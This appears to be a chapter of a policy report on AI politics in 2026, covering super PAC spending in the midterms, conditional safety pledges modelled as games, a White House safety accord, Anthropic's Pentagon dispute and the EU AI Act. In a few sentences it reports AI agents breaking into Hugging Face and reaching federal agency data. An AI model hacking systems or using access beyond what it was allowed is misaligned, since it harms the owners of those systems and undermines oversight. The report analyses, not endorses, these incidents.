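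### Donors and aims

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. Fortune (2025) also named Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway as backers. The network wants one national framework that overrides state AI laws and, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), also aims to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules.

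Public First began a few months later to counter it, and argues for binding rules on frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That limits what the company itself paid for, but having $40 million for public education can let the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

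Each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Meta funded its own committees in state races. One of them, Making Our Tomorrow, became so unpopular in Illinois that a candidate for the state House said he did not want its support, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

Totals for the year differ widely because they cover different groups and periods. The largest comes from Molly White, who runs a tracker of technology money in politics. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the cryptocurrency industry's committees as well as the AI industry's.

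| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two main networks, in primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | All AI-focused super PACs, from federal filings up to 6 November |
| $79 million | White's tracker | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| $250 million | White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

Gage's figure consists of $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. All four totals may omit some money, since Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

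### What spending reveals about a donor

A company can call for regulation for free, but a donor who gives $25 million cannot get the money back. By the logic the economist Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an action is evidence of a person's motives only if someone with other motives would find it too expensive to copy. The size of a gift is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the donor's past giving. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs in the previous election cycle, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, so their gifts to Leading the Future were ordinary for them. The Brockmans had never given on anything like this scale, so their $25 million is better evidence of a strong preference.

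A donor can also give to candidates who are already likely to win. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes Fairshake as spreading small sums among candidates who were always going to win. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in about 92 per cent of its races in 2026. By White's count, its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

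An example shows why the choice of race matters. Suppose that a winner's gratitude is worth 1 to a donor, and that the same sum would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 98 to 98.1 per cent in a safe seat, or from 50 to 53 per cent in a close race. One donor wants only the gratitude, while another also values the candidate's policies at 50.

| Race | Gain to the donor who wants gratitude | Gain to the donor who also wants the policy |
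|---|---|---|
| Safe seat | 0.98 | 0.98 + 0.05 = 1.03 |
| Close race | 0.53 | 0.53 + 1.50 = 2.03 |

With these invented numbers, a donor does better spending on the safe seat unless it values the policy more than about 16 times as much as gratitude, in which case it does better spending on the close race. Where a network spends is therefore better evidence of its motives than how much it spends.

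### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to keep Alex Bores out of Congress in retaliation for his work on New York's RAISE Act. Bores was one of five candidates in the Democratic primary for the 12th District, in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of Public First's spending in his favour range from $12 million in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* to $15 million elsewhere. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) gives a higher total because it includes other pro-safety super PACs.

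Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who won with 39 per cent.

The $8 million probably didn't decide the result. Lasher was already the favourite and was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, while AI money supporting Bores was more than double the amount opposing him. The industry also gained little from the outcome. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

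The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the committees' strategies were "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". Reinhard Selten's chain-store problem (1978) describes a similar tactic, in which a chain with shops in twenty towns considers fighting its first local competitor at a loss to scare off competitors in the other nineteen. If everyone knows that fighting never pays in any one town, nobody believes the threat. David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) showed that a little doubt about this is enough to make the threat work, because the chain can maintain that doubt by fighting early.

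Leading the Future soon removed much of that doubt. Within days of the primary, a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on this scale. Legislators it attacked could also now expect its opponents to spend at least as much defending them.

### Whether other legislators became more cautious

Lawmakers showed little visible caution. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act that summer, and California's legislature kept passing AI bills. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that Leading the Future had entered the race "as a genuinely frightening force" but had left it without frightening many politicians. Calvin had an interest in saying this, since he had campaigned for the laws that the network opposed. Kovacevich, from the other side, thought that the safety groups were presenting a defeat as better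 than it was.

This record has two weaknesses as evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face became public a month after the primary and gave legislators a strong reason to act, so they might have been more cautious without it. Caution is also hard to observe, because legislators seldom announce a decision not to write a bill.

One candidate seemed nervous before the primary. Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat who had called the White House's attempt to preempt state laws "outrageous", and one of its committees spent about $290,000 on advertisements for her. She first told Transformer that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesman said that she had not sought the endorsement. After Transformer asked the network for comment, she issued a warmer statement about listening to industry, then revised it several times. No bill, fallback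 or evidence about risk changed in that time. She may have feared offending the network, or simply not wanted to quarrel with a group that supported her. She was a strong favourite in a safe seat, so she did not need the network's money to win.

### The autumn and the November results

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future disclosed no new donations for July to September. This alone proves little, because the network still had more than $20 million and may not have needed more. Its offshoot Building the Future also disclosed no donations, but it spent $400,000 in South Carolina soon afterwards, so someone must have given it money after the reporting deadline.

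A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In the example above, a donor who wants winners' gratitude more than any particular policy spends this way. In the primaries, by contrast, the two super PAC networks put most of their money into races whose outcome was in doubt.

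Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a contested race. Stan puts the sum at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Even in this race, the group may have initially backed Graham as a likely winner, because Democrats had long regarded the state as out of reach. Its candidates also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

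Public First did better, but its candidates' party mattered more than their views on AI. Gage names nine candidates the network backed. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who takes over Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado. Four of the five Republicans lost. Both groups had the same donors and cause, so the best explanation for the difference is a strong Democratic year, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats.

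The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that spent against candidates friendly to the industry. Gage credits them with eleven defeats in eleven attempts, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the count covers ten people, nine of them Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) gives a baseline from all outside spending in the general election. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races backed winners with 3 per cent of its money, and its Democratic counterpart with 100 per cent.

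Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or noise and have no view on audits of frontier models. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubted that AI had decided many votes, but expected members of Congress to fear the industry's political committees less. The federal bills without preemption that followed fit his prediction, though the large Democratic majorities would also explain them.

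### Donors who stopped giving

For a donor, the question about the text becomes whether the committee still supports what it supported when the donor first gave. The other three questions apply to donors unchanged.

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million and given half of it. At the end of September, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest, and called the subject "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The committee's main aim had not changed, but three states had passed frontier AI laws, light regulation had lost support, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also been asking for compulsory federal rules since June, so Brockman was paying for campaigns against legislators who wanted something similar.

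Brockman cited none of these changes as his reason. If the break-in had persuaded him, he would have had good reason to mention it. According to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), pressure from staff was decisive. The withdrawal therefore looks like a response to the growing trouble the donation was causing him inside his company, rather than bandwagoning or a change of principle.

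By July, seven of those employees had gone beyond complaining and given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That averages about $31,000 each, far less than Brockman gave, but they were opposing a network that their company's president was funding. By Spence's test, their donations may therefore be the most informative of the year.

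Conway's reasons were different again. His aide Jay Carney said in October that Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future, and Hashim and Irwin blame partisan spending that alienated Democratic donors. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) reports that Conway had cut ties with Fairshake in 2024 after it backed the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown. He paid into two industry funds and turned against both, apparently over their treatment of his party. He seems firmly loyal to the party, but his view of AI rules is unclear.

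### Changed messages and late converts

Leading the Future softened its language before its donors changed their minds. When it announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, it threatened legislators across the country. On the night he lost, it issued a statement that did not mention him and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. The Hugging Face break-in happened a month later, so it cannot explain the softer tone. Public opinion, spending by rival groups and the White House's growing interest in regulation had already changed the odds of regulation. The network still wanted one national rulebook that would override state rules, so the change was in its presentation. By October it had spent $200,000 supporting Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending is easier to explain as an attempt to buy goodwill than as part of the network's original purpose.

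Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, was the clearest example of a candidate who joined the coalition late. In mid-October he released an AI platform that called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems that improve themselves. The timing fits either conviction or bandwagoning, because the summer's incidents had supplied new evidence about risk and the issue had also become popular. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats in more than 130 races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. But a candidate who only wanted to benefit from that mood could have attacked data centres, and a ban on superintelligence went well beyond what most of his party was proposing. El-Sayed won, so his votes in the Senate will provide better evidence of his commitment than his platform does.

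Lasher is a better example of conviction. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before any of this money arrived, and by October, after winning the primary in a safe Democratic district, he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He had few votes left to gain by saying so.

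## Voluntary pledges and the White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump that placed no legal duties on them. AI companies had been making similar promises since 2023. Such promises are harder to keep when a rival skips the same precautions and gets ahead, so several companies have made theirs depend on what others do.

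### Promises that depend on a rival

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, for instance by delaying a model until its safeguards are ready. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with A's first. T is the payoff from racing while the other firm holds back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 2, each firm does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a firm gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If its rival races, the firm gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A pledge to hold back as long as the other firm does can last, because neither firm gains by breaking it, but each has to trust the other enough to start. If A thinks B will hold back with probability h, A's expected payoff is 3h from holding back and 2h + (1 − h) from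 racing, so A holds back only if h is above one half.

If T is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. A can promise to hold back if B does, but once B has done so, A gets 4 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it. B can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to believe A.

In the second case, a law that fines a firm more than 1 for racing alone lowers its payoff from 4 to below 3, so the pledge can hold again. Repetition can also help. Suppose the firms face the same choice indefinitely, each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, and a firm that races once permanently loses the other's cooperation. Cheating then yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, while keeping the pledge yields 3 in every round, so a firm does at least as well by keeping it if d is at least one third. If the rival needs two rounds to notice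 the cheating, d has to be at least about 0.58. Pledges therefore last better when firms can quickly see what their rivals are doing. Repetition does not help if one firm can win the race for good with a single lead, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

### The conditions in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. In a note added to its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

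OpenAI put a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model protect the public less once an equally dangerous model is available without them.

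Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, took the clause as a sign that competition drives OpenAI's decisions more than safety does. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether the conditions have been met. The last condition is weaker than it looks, because after a rival has released a dangerous model, almost any single addition to the overall risk will seem small. Two companies with clauses like this could each lower their safeguards in response to the other.

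Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 its policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and the 2024 note had loosened this only if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The revised policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, some with outside review.

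Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping model training while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that tests of dangerous capabilities had not produced the clear lines the first policy relied on. In the table, these reasons amount to a claim that the payoff for holding back alone is 0.

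Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought the change showed that methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. The condition about leading is another weakness. It makes some sense, since a company with a clear lead has room to wait, but when several laboratories are close together, each can say it is not in front, and so nobody pauses.

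Anthropic said the risks were growing when it weakened its promise, so new evidence about risk can't explain the change, but the absence of a federal law and the pace of its rivals can. The new promise depends on Anthropic's private view of where it stands, unlike the company's conditional support for SB 1047 in 2024, which depended on a text anyone could read.

### How companies kept earlier pledges

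Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House by 2024, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

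A score of zero on weight security doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the study measured disclosure and a company may have good reasons to say little about its security. But a rival deciding whether to hold back must rely on the same public record, so the commitment is nearly useless as a condition for other companies' commitments.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published by the time of the study against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached 52 per cent, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.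 Hardly any companies specified the capability level at which they would pause development.

These twelve companies had kept their promise to publish a document, but they did badly on its quality, which the pledge covered in much less detail.

### What the six companies signed

On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The signatories besides Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and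 then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord calls for four layers of control from each company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them in detail. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on them at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company should have | Date agreed in December |
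|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that faults are repaired | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | An independent assessment of the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
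| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The board committees may therefore hold their first compliance review before any auditor has found anything.

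Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. They quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord struck a balance between regulation and room for innovation.

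Signing added little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had supported compulsory audits in Illinois that spring. It was a bigger concession for Google and Meta, whose trade associations had opposed the Illinois law. Both companies voluntarily accepted something close to what their associations had fought as a legal duty, which suggests that their objection was at least partly to enforcement.

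The accord includes no pledge to hold back, but it could make later promises to do so more believable, since outside auditors are one way for firms to find out quickly whether a rival is cheating. However, the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, so rivals will learn almost nothing unless the companies publish the results.

### What moved the White House

The administration had spent the previous year resisting compulsory rules, and in December 2025 it ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws. In May 2026 the White House withdrew a draft order on early government access to new models after David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry, as NOTUS reported. The draft had asked for 90 days' access. The order Trump signed in June asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version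 of AI executive order* (2026), and left companies free to refuse. Its opening lines reject "overly burdensome regulation".

By September the subject had become much harder to avoid. Amodei published an essay calling on every frontier company to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump answered on social media that there was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Sacks suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had helped start the alarm, had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). About two weeks later Trump signed a document that committed companies to watch for models that hack other people's systems.

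The July break-in at Hugging Face can't explain that by itself, because Trump had known about it for weeks when he posted about the conspiracy. More incidents came to light in September, including some in which OpenAI's agents reached data held by federal agencies. These may have mattered more to the government because it was now among the victims. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to this series of failures.

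Public opinion was also against the president. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites polls in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60 per cent wanted to slow development even if China got ahead. Two Republicans in close Senate races, Susan Collins and Mike Rogers, had departed from Trump's message. But AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important, according to the same article. Companies had their own motive, because their leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026).

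The White House took up the public's concern without changing its policy. On the morning of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and the accord says only that it may "make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. This resembles the accommodation of the 1930s employers more than bandwagoning, because genuinely joining the popular side would have meant accepting compulsory rules. Zuckerberg's draft probably mattered too, if only because it gave the president something he could sign without losing industry support.

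Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now wants federal agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists the other leaders as Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor.

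The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Michael took on building a reporting system. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December deadlines are its main result so far. They make a broken promise easier to spot, but the only penalty is embarrassment or the displeasure of an administration that has many other ways to hurt a company.

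### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had already suffered serious consequences from that displeasure. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, and early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and kill targets without human involvement. Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop the exceptions. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

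Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the "lawful purposes" language but said its contract still protected similar limits.

The contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, then running at about $14 billion a year. The label was a much greater threat, because it could scare off any customer that also did business with the military. Anthropic's executives told a court that the label might cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation while it considered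 the case.

Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence of principled commitment among the positions AI companies took in this period. The company kept insisting on its exceptions as the Pentagon's threats grew, and no new fact about surveillance or weapons made those exceptions less important. Claude went to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and many of the engineers Anthropic competes to hire admired the decision. Together these made up for some of its losses, but Amodei could not have counted on either when he refused, and neither was obviously worth billions.

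Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause in the same week, arguing that a rival would carry on regardless. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon showed that this was true of military work too. Anthropic held the position that lost it a customer and perhaps some revenue, but gave up the one that could have lost it its place at the frontier. The refusal is therefore good evidence that the company will accept at least that much loss for a principle, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a pause put the whole business at risk.

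The dispute also matters for the Force because Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, is now building the system through which Anthropic is supposed to report its failures. If Anthropic expects him to use its reports against it, it has a reason to report late.

### Agreeing to slow down

Sacks responded to the September calls for a slowdown by writing that the companies set the frontier themselves and could agree to slow down without waiting for regulation. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Vance said much the same. They are right if racing alone has a payoff of 2, since a mutual pledge would then hold without enforcement. If the payoff is 4, each company would break the pledge as soon as the others kept it, so a sincere company would ask for a law. Nobody knows which number is closer. A laboratory that expects AI to speed up its own research has reason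 to think that even a short lead would be very valuable, which suggests the payoff is closer to 4.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more definite proposal, under which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

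Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that come next, its perplexity over them is 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Perplexity is attractive for a conditional pledge because outsiders could check a single number.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. An arms control limit has shifted effort in a similar way before. After the 1972 agreement between the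 United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile.

Kaplan's objections are strong, but someone opposed to any limit could have made them too. The published data, which other laboratories can compare with their own, sets him apart from such an opponent. Both companies have now asked for a joint limit without binding themselves to one, so neither has yet given anything up.

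Even a workable limit might be illegal. On 18 September subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to produce less is a standard example. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), separate statements that happen to match are not enough, and plaintiffs must give some reason to infer an actual agreement. Altman's "I agree with Dario" will feature in the complaint, but agreeing with an essay falls well short of making such an agreement.

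A successful conditional pledge would carry more antitrust risk than those remarks. If one company says "I will hold back if you do" and a rival then holds back, the exchange looks very much like an offer and an acceptance. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for agreeing not to compete.

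Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Ferguson, whose commission enforces antitrust law, attended the December meeting where the companies set their dates, so they can probably assume that he does not object to the accord. Even with his approval, private plaintiffs could still sue. A limit written into law would prevent such suits, because companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI set such a limit.

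## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The White House accord placed no legal duties on the companies that signed it, but most of them already had legal duties in Europe. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for such models out of the Act, then voted for it along with every other member state. In 2025 the companies were able to sign a voluntary code of practice on how to obey the Act, and Meta refused.

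### Three governments against binding rules

The first version of the Act dealt with uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*). By the autumn of 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the national governments, were working on a tiered system with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

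In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed it. They called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to adopt the rules but would be bound by them once they did. There would be no penalties at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) also reported. The governments reasoned that the danger lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself.

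The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn and attributed it to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. The most important were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, both small companies that trained general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, advocated for the company. Mistral also had a reasonable economic case, because a start-up competing with Google would have to spread the cost of compliance over far fewer customers. By Kennard's formula, it could lose profit while its larger rival gained.

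The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. Negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

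France, Germany and Italy lost their main point, because these duties are law and the Commission can fine companies that break them. But they did get a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance, and fines that would start a year after the duties did, which is close to having no penalties at first.

### Who could block the Act

The governments still had to approve the deal. A law of this kind passes in the Council if at least 15 of the 27 states vote for it and together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block it, as can a smaller group with more than 35 per cent of the population. The treaties require that smaller group to include at least four states, so the three largest countries can't block a law by themselves. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

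Germany has about 19 per cent of the EU's population, France 15 and Italy 13. IAPP reported that Austria, with 2 per cent, also had reservations in January 2024.

| Governments opposed | States | Share of population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47% | No, one state short |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 4 | 49% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 3 | 30% | No, short of both |
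| France, Austria | 2 | 17% | No |

The three large states had more than enough population for a blocking minority and needed only a fourth government. Even Malta, with about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population, would have been enough. In a group of exactly four, each member is indispensable, so Austria's objection mattered as much as Germany's.

Germany moved first. On Tuesday 30 January the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had dropped his opposition after reaching a compromise. Germany's change of position ended the blocking minority. Italy followed, and Startupbusiness' *EU countries all agree on the text of the AI Act* suggests that it did so because it was about to host the G7, where AI would be a main topic, and because it was the only one of the three countries without a leading AI start-up to protect.

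In theory France could still have blocked the Act with Austria, Spain and Poland, as the four states had about 36 per cent of the EU's population. But Spain had negotiated the deal as chair of the Council in December. Without Germany, Italy and Spain, France would have needed at least five other governments, and there is no sign that it had them. On Friday 2 February, the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the Act.

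Nine days earlier, most governments were still complaining that they had not had time to study the text, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws*. Like the Senate's 99–1 vote, the unanimous result shows little about how many wanted the measure.

### What France got for its vote

The French finance ministry told Agence Europe, "We have been heard". A person close to the talks said that a declaration accompanying the agreement met some governments' wishes. But the declaration did not amend the law, and another source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes to the text. France also said that it would like to host the AI Office, the Commission department that would enforce the rules on models. The ministry intended to be "very closely involved in its work" wherever the office was located.

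The answers to the four questions depend on the starting date. Between the November paper and February, the text changed a good deal, partly in the direction France wanted. But France kept resisting after the December deal, and *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (Briganti, 2024) describes it as the leader of the discontent, so the changes made by December can't explain a switch in February. The fallback stayed the same throughout the last week, since a defeat would have sent negotiators back to the table with European elections due in June. No new evidence about AI risk appeared. Apart from the declaration, only the Act's prospects changed in those days, as Germany and Italy had made its passage nearly certain.

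This looks like bandwagoning, especially given the ministry's remarks about the AI Office. In the support formula, m had fallen almost to zero, so the weight on winning mostly determined France's support. A government that wants to influence how officials apply a law is better off having voted for it, so France resembles Schweller's convention delegates.

This judgement needs some qualification. France's vote partly followed custom, since governments in the Council usually join a majority they cannot block. The vote also covered the whole Act, most of which France had never opposed.

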